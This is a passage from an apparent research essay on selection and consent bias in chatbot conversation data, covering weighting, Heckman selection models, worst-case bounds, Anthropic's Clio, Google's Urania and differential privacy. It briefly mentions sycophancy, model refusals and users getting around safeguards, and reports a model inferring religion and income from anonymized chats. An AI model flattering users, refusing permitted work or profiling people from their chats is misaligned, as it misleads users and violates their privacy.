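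Researchers who collect donated data can ask donors about themselves, but they may still lack the variables they need for weighting. Hase and Haim (2024) point out in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?* that weighting relies on assumptions that are often impossible to test. They give the example of people who forget to donate while waiting for a platform to prepare their data. Researchers can't adjust for this without knowing how long each person waited.

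Hase and Haim also tried to prevent the bias, in experiments with 345 students and 2,039 members of an online panel. They tested technical support, personalized incentives and appeals to the social value of the research. None of these effectively reduced nonresponse or the bias it caused, so donation studies will probably still need weighting.

### Inferring traits from what people write

Software could infer the missing traits from the chats. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how well this works on ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also given their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users stated such details outright, then had Meta's Llama 3.3 infer the details from the remaining messages.

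Llama's labels had an F1 score of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age in four brackets. The F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Llama identified only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, so a researcher who weighted by its labels would have no older users to count more heavily.

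Even random mistakes in the age labels greatly weaken the correction. In the original example, the raw estimate is 34% and the truth is 25%. If software labels 70% of each age group correctly, it labels 620 chats as young, of which 37% are about coding, and 380 as old, of which 29% are. Weighting the two groups equally gives 33%, which removes only one of the nine percentage points of error.

Llama's mistakes depended on what people wrote about. It tended to label people who wrote about technical subjects as male and people with contemporary interests as young. Suppose software labels every coding chat as young and every other chat correctly. The "old" group then contains no coding chats, and the weighted estimate falls to about 21%. This is closer to the truth than the raw figure, but the labels wrongly suggest that old users never code.

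Before filtering, Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, but only about one message in 200 revealed an age. Users who mention their age may also differ from those who don't.

Software that inferred traits more accurately would create a greater privacy problem. People who shared their chats on the understanding that the data was anonymous may not have agreed to let anyone infer their religion or income from it. For 212 Indian donors, Llama scored 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion and 0.56 for income. Zaman and Garimella recommend that anyone who releases chat data require recipients to sign agreements that prohibit profiling. Such an agreement would also prevent researchers from inferring traits for weighting, unless it made an exception. Asking users a few optional questions when they agree to share would be more accurate and more honest, though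 some would skip them.

### Which population totals exist

Even when researchers know who shared, they need totals for the population they want to describe. Good ones exist for national populations but not for chatbot conversations:

| Population | Source | Traits available |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | American Community Survey | Age, sex, education, race, region |
| US adults | Current Population Survey | Voter registration |
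| US adults | General Social Survey, Pew's Religious Landscape Study | Party, ideology, religion |
| US voters | Exit polls | Party, ideology, previous vote |
| UK residents | Census | Age, sex, ethnicity, education, work, housing, health |
| Chatbot users | Surveys about AI use | Whatever the survey asks, with its own errors |
| All chats with one product | The developer's records | Account details and amount of use, mostly unpublished |

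Researchers sometimes have to combine sources. Mercer and colleagues started with the American Community Survey and used statistical models to fill in answers to questions that appeared only in other surveys. The resulting synthetic population had every variable they needed, but the filled-in values depended on the models.

Weighting shared chats to match a national census adjusts the sample toward the population of the whole country, including people who have never used a chatbot. To describe ChatGPT users, researchers need totals for ChatGPT users. OpenAI's published statistics omit users who opted out of training, so weighting WildChat to match those statistics would carry over the omission.

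To estimate a share of chats, the totals also have to count chats rather than users. If young users in the example had twice as many chats as old users, coding would make up (2 × 40% + 10%) / 3, or 30%, of all chats. Weighting the two age groups equally would still give 25%, which is the average across users.

### HUMAINE's population-weighted rankings

The recruitment site Prolific has used population weights to compare AI models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes its HUMAINE project, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers recruited people from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. The dataset has since grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models,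 according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026).

A statistical model estimated each AI model's baseline skill and how much better or worse it did with each group. The researchers then adjusted the baseline to the population:

adjusted skill = baseline + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

For each trait, the adjustment is the average across its groups, weighted by their share of the population. This closely resembles MRP, but it adds the effects of the three traits together, so the researchers didn't need population totals for combinations such as older Asian Republicans. They did have to assume that age changes people's preferences in the same way whatever their ethnicity or politics. Petrova and colleagues describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political totals must come from another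 source.

Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. A leaderboard with mostly young voters would have overrated it, and weighting by age corrects for that. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

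Petrova and colleagues did not weight by gender or education, and they acknowledge that both could reveal further differences. Giving older participants more weight changes whose preferences count, but it can't make the conversations typical of ordinary use, because they came from paid sessions with two chatbots. Information seeking accounted for 71.5% of them, compared with about a fifth of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, although the two studies defined it differently.

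### Rare users and people who don't use chatbots

Almost everyone on Prolific has used a chatbot. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) recruited 500 Americans there in September 2025 for *Attention to Non-Adopters* and found that fewer than 5% had never used one, compared with the 66% of all Americans who had never used ChatGPT. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. A Prolific sample could match the census perfectly on age and ethnicity and still consist almost entirely of people who have used chatbots.

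Zhou and colleagues propose giving more weight to non-adopters when people label data or judge replies, and to infrequent users in conversation logs. For the judges, they point to jury learning, in which researchers decide how much each group's opinions should count. This is feasible but reduces precision. If 5% of judges were non-adopters and researchers wanted them to count for 66% of the total, each non-adopter would need a weight of about 13, and 1,000 judges would have an effective sample size of about 113. Recruiting more non-adopters is usually better. Zhou and colleagues did this for their own survey by turning away some of the chatbot users who applied.

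The simplest way to give infrequent users more weight in conversation logs is to divide each chat's weight by the number of chats its user has. *AI Fiction in the Wild* did something equivalent when it counted one conversation per WildChat user. This weighting is right when the target is the average user, but it would distort an estimate of the model's overall use. A developer might reasonably prefer it anyway when choosing what to improve, because otherwise the people who use a chatbot most have the most influence over it.

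People who have never used a chatbot have no chats to weight, and infrequent users are a poor substitute for them because they have tried one. In a June 2025 Pew survey, a fifth of Americans had never heard of ChatGPT.

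## When sharing depends on the conversation itself

Weighting can't correct for nonignorable selection, which arises when people withhold chats because of what is in them. Two users may have the same age, subscription and habits, but one has been asking about bankruptcy and turns training off, while the other leaves it on. Researchers can try to model how sharing depends on content, or collect more information about the people who refused. If they can do neither, they can still work out how wrong an estimate might be.

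### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known model of this kind in the 1970s. Economists use it for outcomes they can observe only for some people, such as wages, which they see only for people who have jobs. It consists of two equations, given here in the notation of Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable*:

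outcome = α + Xβ + V

a person shares if Zγ + ε ≥ 0

X stands for the traits that affect the outcome and Z for the traits that affect sharing. β and γ are the sizes of those effects, and α is a baseline. V and ε cover everything the researchers didn't measure, and in the model they jointly follow a normal distribution. If V and ε are correlated, selection is nonignorable. The correlation is negative if, for example, people who confide in a chatbot more than their traits would predict are also unusually reluctant to share.

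Among the people who shared, the average outcome is:

α + Xβ + σ × φ(Zγ) / Φ(Zγ)

Here σ is the covariance of V and ε, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, which equals the person's chance of sharing. The fraction, called the inverse Mills ratio, is larger for people who were unlikely to share. *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) describes Heckman's two steps for fitting the model. Researchers first use data on everyone to estimate each person's chance of sharing and calculate the ratio from it. They then regress the outcome on the traits and the ratio, using only the people who shared. The coefficient on the ratio is the estimate of σ.

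Suppose researchers score how much users confide in a chatbot, and the true average is 5. They offer a random half of the users a small reward for sharing their conversations and the other half a large one. With the small reward, 20% share, and their average score is 3.60. With the large one, 80% share, and their average is 4.65. The inverse Mills ratios for the two groups are 1.40 and 0.35, respectively. Random assignment gives both groups the same true average, so selection must account for the whole difference in scores. The score falls by 1.05 as the ratio rises by 1.05, so σ is −1. At a ratio of zero, where everyone would share, the score would be 4.65 + 0.35 = 5, which is the true average.

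The reward is an excluded variable, meaning it affects whether people share but not the outcome, so researchers can leave it out of the outcome equation. Suppose instead that everyone got the same offer and the two groups were people under 30 and people over 50. The difference in scores might come from selection or from older people confiding more than younger ones, and researchers couldn't tell which from the shared chats alone.

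Software can fit the model without an excluded variable because the inverse Mills ratio is a curved function of the traits, while the traits enter the outcome equation linearly. But *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) points out that the ratio is often almost linear in practice. As the chance of sharing rises from 10% to 40%, the ratio falls from about 1.75 to 0.97 and stays within about 0.02 of a straight line. The correction then depends on that slight curvature and on the errors being normally distributed. Kim and Lee warn that the estimates can be poor in this case.

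Kim and Lee's own method requires at least one continuous trait, such as age, and a chance of sharing that varies with the traits in a suitably nonlinear way, which researchers can check. It doesn't require an excluded variable or normal errors. It can't separate the baseline α from the selection bias, so it could help estimate how confiding varies with age, but not what percentage of all chats are emotional.

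### The correction in the Character.AI study

Zhang and colleagues used Heckman's model whenever they analyzed the donated Character.AI chats. Their selection equation predicts who donated from four characteristics:

| Characteristic | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time since joining (tenure) | 0.07 | 0.092 |
| Gender: male | −0.11 | 0.213 |
| Gender: non-binary | 0.45 | 0.012 |
| Age | −0.01 | 0.002 |
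| Being single | 0.32 | < 0.001 |

For a user with a 21% chance of donating, being single would raise the chance to about 31%, while one more unit of tenure would raise it only to about 23%.

The model has no excluded variable, because the equation for well-being also includes tenure, gender, age and relationship status. The correction therefore relies on the slight curvature of the inverse Mills ratio. Removing tenure from the well-being equation wouldn't help much, because its effect on donation is weak. It would also be hard to justify, since longer-standing users scored higher on both intensity of use and self-disclosure, either of which could be related to their well-being.

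The selection equation also omits self-disclosure, intensity and well-being, although all three predicted donation in the team's separate regression. Omitting well-being is defensible, since it is the outcome and the correlated errors are supposed to account for it. Omitting intensity is more serious, because it was strongly related to donation and appears in the well-being equation.

Heckman's model is usually used when the outcome is missing for people who didn't take part. In this survey, all 1,131 Character.AI users had reported their well-being, and only the non-donors' chats were missing. The researchers could therefore also have weighted the donors using well-being, intensity and self-disclosure, then checked whether the results agreed with Heckman's model. Neither method would correct for the chats that donors held back, because both treat donation as one yes-or-no decision per person.

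In an earlier version of the paper, *The Rise of AI Companions*, the researchers tried to test whether self-disclosure changed the relationship between companionship chats and well-being. The Heckman model did not converge: the software could not find a stable solution. The researchers suspected that they had too few donors to estimate the correlation between the two errors. Their main finding doesn't depend on the Heckman correction, because it also held in the survey answers of all 1,131 users.

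### Following up people who refused

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to learn about people who don't answer a survey. Researchers choose some of them at random and try again with a more expensive method that is likelier to get a reply. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, describe this as a feature of many modern survey designs. The estimate combines the two groups:

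estimate = share who consented × their average + share who refused × average in the follow-up

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users consent and 5% of their chats are about debt. The developer contacts 200 of the others at random, and all of them agree to let software count their recent chats by subject. If 15% of those chats are about debt and everyone chats equally often, the estimate for all users is 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 15% = 8%. The random choice is essential because the first 200 refusers to change their minds would probably be the ones who most resembled the people who had already agreed.

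A user who turned off training has made a choice, unlike a survey nonrespondent, who may have missed the letter. It seems acceptable to ask such a user once for something smaller, such as a few survey answers or a count of subjects, if ignoring the request has no consequences. Reading the chats they refused to share to find out why they refused would defeat the purpose of asking. What the law allows depends on the country and on what the company told its users. Opting out of training doesn't necessarily forbid every kind of research, but it doesn't give permission for research either.

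### Linking survey answers to chats

Researchers can require less from participants by giving sharers and non-sharers a short survey about what they use the chatbot for, then linking the answers to the chats of those who agree to share. The linked data show how survey answers correspond to real conversations. Suppose that among sharers, emotional chats make up 12% of conversations for people who say they use the chatbot for support and 2% for people who say they don't. If 40% of sharers and 60% of non-sharers say they use it for support, the predicted emotional share is 6% for sharers (0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 2%) and 8% for non-sharers (0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2%).

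This only works if a "yes" means the same thing in both groups, and answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. On Character.AI, 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51.1% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot. A researcher who asked only about the main purpose would have missed most of these people. Some users will also conceal what they do, as paid survey workers apparently did when researchers asked whether they had used AI to complete studies.

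If someone declines to share a conversation, researchers should keep only the answers that person chose to give. Researchers need separate permission to link those answers to account records, even just to the number of chats, and some people will refuse that too.

Researchers can also record the step at which people drop out. Hase and Haim distinguish between participants who give up while waiting for a platform to prepare their data and those who give up when they see what they are about to donate. The first group may have forgotten, but people in the second are more likely to have objected to something in the file. The step alone can therefore suggest that someone refused because of the content, without revealing that content.

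### Randomly varying incentives and defaults

The reward example above also provides a simple test for selection bias. Randomly chosen groups should have the same true average, so if the estimate changes with the consent rate, the people who consent must differ from those who don't. If c₁ and c₂ are the consent rates in the two groups and y₁ and y₂ are the averages among those who consented, the average for people who share only under the second offer is:

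(c₂y₂ − c₁y₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

This assumes that everyone who accepts the first offer would also accept the second. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) explains that the incentive must also affect response rates without affecting the responses themselves. A consent notice that makes people write more cautiously would violate the second assumption.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tested the approach on a survey about work during Norway's COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway had drawn a random sample of adults, randomly assigned payments for taking part, and linked the sample to official records, so the researchers knew the true averages for people who hadn't answered. Participants' employment and earnings differed substantially from nonparticipants', and adjusting for many known characteristics did little to close the gap. Some common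 weighting methods widened it. The answers also differed between payment groups, so the test correctly detected the bias.

Larger payments raised participation but could make the bias worse, because the people they attracted were even less like the nonparticipants than those who had answered for less money. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing active nonparticipants, who saw the invitation and decided the payment was too low, from passive ones, who never saw it. Both groups differed from participants, but in opposite directions, so a payment and a reminder email changed the sample in different ways. Standard selection models allow for only one kind of nonparticipation, and here their results were either very imprecise or far from the truth. A model that allowed for both kinds came closer to the truth.

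Chatbot users probably divide in a similar way, since most of those in the British survey didn't know about the training setting. These inattentive users share their chats under opt-out but not under opt-in, so a developer could learn about them by randomly assigning users to the two rules. Suppose 20% of users share under opt-in and 8% of their chats are about health, while 93% share under opt-out and 11% of their chats are about health. By the formula above, health makes up about 11.8% of chats from people who share only by default. The experiment still provides no data on the 7% who don't share under either rule. Health would make up 10.2% of all chats if none of theirs were about it, and 17.2% if all of them were.

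An experiment on defaults requires only the number of people who refuse, not data about them, but it raises a different ethical problem because a default that people overlook collects chats from users who never really agreed. A fairer version would show everyone a clear choice and vary the size of a modest reward or the wording of the request. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Can't get enough data?*, designed such an experiment for social media data with more than 2,000 members of a German online panel. They randomly varied whether they described the study as a survey or, from the start, as a data donation project, and whether the request emphasized learning about oneself, helping research or neither. They planned to examine how these changes affected who donated and how many did.

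An excluded variable is useful only if it changes the consent rate. Hase and Haim randomly assigned appeals and personalized incentives, but these had no clear effect on participation, so they would make poor excluded variables.

Anthropic's 2025 switch from opt-in to opt-out resembled an experiment on defaults, but without random assignment. The company could compare the topics of shared chats before and after the change. A sudden rise in health chats might mean inattentive users ask about health more often than people who opt in, but it might also reflect a new model or the start of the school year. Existing users could also choose when to respond to the pop-up, which complicates the comparison. Comparing people who joined just before the change with people who joined just after would avoid some of these problems, but the comparison could cover only a few weeks because the earlier group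 soon faced the new choice too.

### Worst-case bounds

Even with no information about the missing chats, simple arithmetic limits what the true share can be. If c is the proportion of chats that users consented to share and s is the share of those that concern some subject, the true share must lie between:

c × s and c × s + (1 − c)

The lower limit assumes that none of the missing chats are about the subject, and the upper limit assumes that all of them are. If the observed share is 5%, the limits are:

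| Chats with consent | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 33.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 81% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 99.05% |

With 1% consent, the bounds are almost useless. They are not much better for the Character.AI survey, in which 21% of users donated conversations and sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of them. If donors shared all their conversations and non-donors had as many each, the share for all 1,131 users could be anywhere from 17% to 96%.

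The consent rate in the formula has to be the share of chats, not users, covered by consent. If 70% of users consent but the others each have twice as many chats, only about 54% of chats are covered (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 2)), and the upper limit rises from 33.5% to about 49%. The bounds don't account for random error or mistakes in classifying the chats.

New information narrows the bounds. In the debt example, suppose only half of the refusers in the follow-up had cooperated, and 15% of their chats were about debt. Chats from the remaining 15% of users would still be unknown, so the true share would lie between 5.8% and 20.8%, a range half as wide as the original.

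Researchers can also narrow the bounds by adding assumptions. For example, assuming that people are never more willing to share chats about debt than other chats raises the lower limit from 3.5% to 5%. But in the Norwegian survey, some seemingly weak assumptions produced ranges that excluded the true value by a wide margin, so it's better to report the range with and without each assumption.

### How selective sharing would have to be

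The upper limit of 33.5% describes an extreme case. To produce it, people would have to share every chat on other subjects but only about one in ten of their chats about debt. A sensitivity analysis asks what degree of selective sharing would overturn a conclusion, so that readers can judge whether it is plausible. If r is the sharing rate for one subject divided by the rate for all others, then:

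true share = s / (s + r(1 − s))

| Sharing rate relative to other subjects | True share if 5% of shared chats concern the subject |
|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 5% |
| 0.8 | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 17.4% |

Suppose a report concludes that debt accounts for less than a tenth of all chats. The value of r at which this stops being true is the odds of the observed share divided by the odds of the threshold:

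r = (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.47

The conclusion fails if people share debt chats less than about 47% as often as other chats. For comparison, one more unit of intensity in the Character.AI donation regression multiplied a typical user's chance of donating by roughly 0.6. The comparison is rough because that ratio describes differences between people and the scale's units are arbitrary, but it suggests that a ratio of 0.47 would be strong but possible selection.

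The same calculation works for published findings. OpenAI's 2025 study found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. If the true share were 5%, such messages would have to enter the data only about 37% as often as others. If 7% of all messages came from people who had opted out, about 46% of their messages would have to be about these topics to explain the gap, which is hard to believe. Deletion is a likelier cause, so publishing how many messages users delete would be more useful than increasing the sample size.

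The finding that more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work is much harder to overturn. Personal messages would have to be at least 2.3 times as likely as work messages to enter the data for their true share to be half or less. Most reasons for withholding chats apply at least as strongly to personal messages as to work messages, so for individual accounts, selective sharing has probably made the personal share look too small.

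## Analyzing everyone's chats without reading them

Researchers need bounds and sensitivity tests because they can't see the chats that people withhold. The company that runs the chatbot usually still has those chats. In aggregate analysis, software processes the conversations and releases only group-level results, so nobody has to read them. A company could count what all its users talk about, including people who would never publish or donate a chat.

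### How Clio works

Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five main steps:

1. **Extracting attributes.** A small Claude model answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Ordinary code works out simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
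2. **Grouping conversations.** Another program converts each answer into 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of groups, placing each one in the group whose average is closest.
3. **Summarizing groups.** A larger Claude model receives 50 answers from a group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a title and a short description that set the group apart, again without private details.
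4. **Dropping small groups.** The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. **Auditing.** A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts see the descriptions and the counts. If a question has fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no", the system skips the grouping and counts each answer.

Tamkin and colleagues had to read 200 chats to test the accuracy of Clio's summaries. Half were chosen at random and half had been flagged as potentially harmful. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate, and the most common error was leaving out part of a long conversation that covered several topics. In a separate test with 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, Clio assigned 94% to the correct topic out of 20. Accuracy was 95.4% in English and 92.7% in Georgian, the lowest of the 15 languages. For invented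 chats about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%.

These results are about topics, and Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that the original tests didn't cover questions about Claude's behavior or users' emotions. It also says the descriptions tend to exaggerate problems, so ordinary agreement with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same conversations can produce different groups, so Anthropic recommends questions with fixed answers for estimating how common something is.

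In the privacy test, an automated auditor looked for details that could identify a person, a small group or an organization. It found them in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the final descriptions. The sample size is 5,000 conversations in the paper's text but 25,000 in a table. The auditor correctly judged about 98% of 1,237 test examples, but it is also a prompted model, so it may overlook the same details as the models that wrote the descriptions.

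In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results of three studies. They couldn't identify anyone, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from Clio in tests with synthetic medical chats, so its safeguards don't guarantee privacy.

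### Who is still missing

If a company samples at random from all conversations, each one has the same consent propensity. The covariance in Bethlehem's formula is then zero, and so is the consent bias. Random error is also small in a sample of 250,000 conversations, where a subject that makes up 5% of all chats would have a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points.

Classification errors can be much larger than that. Suppose 2% of chats are about debt, and the software recognizes 90% of them but also mislabels 1% of all other chats as being about debt. The measured share would be 2% × 90% + 98% × 1%, or about 2.8%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

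Clio's early studies almost certainly included people who had never agreed to training. Training was still opt-in at the time, yet Tamkin and colleagues drew a random sample of a million conversations and reported no such restriction. They relied on a privacy policy that allowed Anthropic to analyze aggregated, anonymized conversations. Even so, several kinds of people and conversations remain outside the results:

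- Business customers and developers who use the API.
- Accounts covered by agreements that stop Anthropic from retaining their data.
- Chats that users deleted before Anthropic drew the sample, if the company no longer had them. Tamkin and colleagues don't explain how they handled deletion.
- People who use a different chatbot, or none.
- Anything users decided not to type because they didn't trust the company with it.

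Most of these omissions are coverage errors, but deletion can depend on what a chat contains. Anthropic (2026) reported in its June economic index that it now samples conversations every day, which could capture some chats before their users delete them. That would make the statistics more complete, but people who delete a chat may not expect it to be counted.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

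Until 2026, only Anthropic's staff and collaborators could choose what to ask about Claude conversations. Anthropic then let three outside groups design their own studies: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. All the conversations in these studies came from April and May 2026.

| Group | Sample | Eligible users | Conversations in groups that Anthropic redacted or removed |
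|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | Free, Pro and Max plans | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | Free, Pro and Max plans | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | The same plans, but only users who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models | 2.96% |

Anthropic says the users in METR's sample "opted in", but the setting has been opt-out since 2025, and Wheeler classifies it that way. The sample therefore probably includes many people who never thought about the setting and excludes those who objected. Programmers who work on confidential code have an obvious reason to object, so the results may not apply to their work.

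It is less clear which rule applied to the Claude.ai samples. Anthropic lists only the eligible plans. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study, describes a random sample of consumer conversations and doesn't mention the training setting either. Anthropic stated the restriction for Claude Code, so it would probably have stated one for Claude.ai if one had applied. Stanford and Oxford therefore most likely received results that included people who had refused training. No one has confirmed this, and Anthropic should, because it determines whether the two studies avoided consent bias.

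Shao and colleagues found that people direct the work in 72% of conversations and that about half of all conversations involve some friction, such as a misunderstanding. They also report that 56% of tasks were consequential or high-stakes, meaning they affected other people, were hard to undo or could do serious damage if they went wrong. Anthropic's announcement described this as "over half of Claude conversations", but the 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task with clear stakes. The share of all conversations is about 37%. Similarly, Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations that the researchers assessed for teaching, or about 47% of the total.

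Oxford and METR had only early results when Anthropic announced the pilot in August. The Oxford team found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR's preliminary estimates suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

Once the researchers had their data, Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential business information and information that would help people break its usage rules. It had no say over their conclusions, and it published the same aggregate results that they received. But Anthropic chose the partners from groups it already knew, paid for the analysis, helped word the questions and had the final say on what data to release.

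Anthropic says it shared most findings about misuse and redacted only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues describe the omissions more broadly, as conversations that broke the usage policies. Either way, removing 4% of conversations can't change a common result much, but it could hide most of a rare kind of misuse.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions and on reviewers noticing mistakes. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit instead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, define it by comparing two datasets that differ by one conversation:

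P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including someone's conversation can make any published result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so anyone who sees the result learns little about whether that conversation was in the data.

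Before publishing a count, a company can add a random whole number to it that is usually close to zero. With ε = 1, the standard method gives a number between −3 and 3 about 97% of the time. If 10,000 of 100,000 conversations are emotional, the company might publish 9,998 or 10,001. Researchers can still use the count, but nobody can tell from it whether a particular person's conversation was among the 10,000.

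That noise is negligible beside the consent bias in the earlier example of emotional chats:

| Source of error | Typical size, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Noise that protects one conversation | 0.001 |
| Noise that protects up to 100 conversations from one user | 0.14 |
| Random sampling of 100,000 conversations | 0.09 |
| Consent bias | 4.7 |

Protecting a whole user requires more noise because one person's chats can change the count by more than one. Even with a limit of 100 conversations per user, the typical noise is about a thirtieth of the consent bias. For a common subject, a slightly noisy count of everyone's chats is therefore far more accurate than an exact count of the chats people volunteered.

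### Google's and Apple's systems

Counting is the easy case. Text descriptions are harder because one unusual phrase can reveal a person, and Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply differential privacy to Clio's output. Liu and colleagues, at Google, designed Urania to do it:

1. An algorithm with built-in noise chooses the centers of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
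2. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that fall below a minimum.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list.
4. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
5. Another model writes the description from the most common keywords alone.

The last model receives no conversations, so it can't leak details from them. The guarantee holds even if a model fails to follow its instructions, which is a major advantage over Clio. But it covers only single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting a user's whole history to future work.

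They tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio:

| ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |

The values of ε add up. In the setting that recovered 72% of the topics, ε totals 15 for grouping and keywords alone, which formally allows one conversation to make a result up to about 3 million times as likely. The actual leak may be far smaller, but such a weak guarantee offers little reassurance. The strictest setting reduced the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300.

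Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping step systematically loses certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. If it loses unusual ones, the privacy method itself creates a selection bias. Readers wouldn't be able to detect the problem from the remaining descriptions. An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to those of the simplified Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons, even though many topics had disappeared.

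Google has since used the method on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests for Google's image tool, Nano Banana, without anyone viewing the images or chats. In separate 2025 work on "provably private" insights, Google runs the analysis inside protected hardware so outsiders can check which program handles the data.

Apple also began using differential privacy in 2025 to learn how people use its AI features, but only among users who had opted in to sharing device analytics. The added noise protects these users' privacy. It doesn't correct for the absence of users who didn't opt in, so a private dataset can still be unrepresentative.

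### What minimum group sizes hide

Both Clio and Urania drop small groups, because a description of five people's conversations could easily identify one of them. This also hides uncommon needs. Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum, but Microsoft's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reported only results that covered more than 200 users. If one conversation in 2,000 were about caring for a child with a rare disease, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 125 of them, and a minimum of 200 users would remove them all. A service that handled 100 million conversations a month would have 50,000 about this need each month.

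Small languages disappear when researchers divide the data further. A language used in 0.5% of conversations would have 1,250 in the same sample, enough to appear in a list of languages. If those were spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic would have only about 62, too few for researchers to learn what the language's speakers wanted. The Stanford data included 153 countries, but Shao and colleagues compared learning habits in only the 19 with at least 2,000 conversations.

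Larger samples help with this problem, though not with consent bias. A sample of 2.5 million would include about 1,250 conversations about the rare disease. Researchers can also sample more heavily from small languages, as Anthropic did when it compared Claude's values across 20 languages. But the grouping algorithm might merge a rare subject with a bigger one, and Anthropic combines some groups that are too small to release. Anthropic also plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial College test, so future studies will need bigger samples to reveal the same subjects.

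The same rule makes Clio a poor way to find rare failures, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's safety staff use a version without minimum sizes and can trace its results to individual accounts. The company can therefore investigate a few dangerous conversations that outside researchers would not know about.

### Analysis without specific consent

Many people who turn training off probably assume that the company will leave their chats alone. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users about the analysis but mentions no way to opt out. A broad privacy policy may make this legal, but few users will have read it. Even with names removed, someone can object to having a conversation studied at all, or to a finding that reflects badly on a group they belong to.

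Tamkin and colleagues reply that the public needs to know how people use AI, and that Clio can show this without exposing anyone. They consulted civil liberties and privacy experts, and argue that publishing the method is better than using it secretly. Leaving out everyone who objects to training would also give the needs of the most cautious users less influence on research and products. Survey participants cared more about anonymity and knowing that their data was being collected than about being asked first, which gives some support to the case for Clio.

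The case is strong for counting broad topics. It is weaker for detailed questions about people's feelings or beliefs, or if the company uses the results mainly to sell more subscriptions. The safety version is another reason for caution, because a system that can produce anonymous statistics can also lead staff to particular accounts if its settings are changed.

A separate switch for aggregate research would let people who object opt out without distorting the statistics much. Suppose 2% of conversations came from users who turned it off, and 5% of the rest were about debt. The true share would be between 4.9%, if none of the excluded conversations were about debt, and 6.9%, if all of them were. Companies could publish the refusal rate with the results so that readers could calculate this range.

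### Results that outsiders can't check

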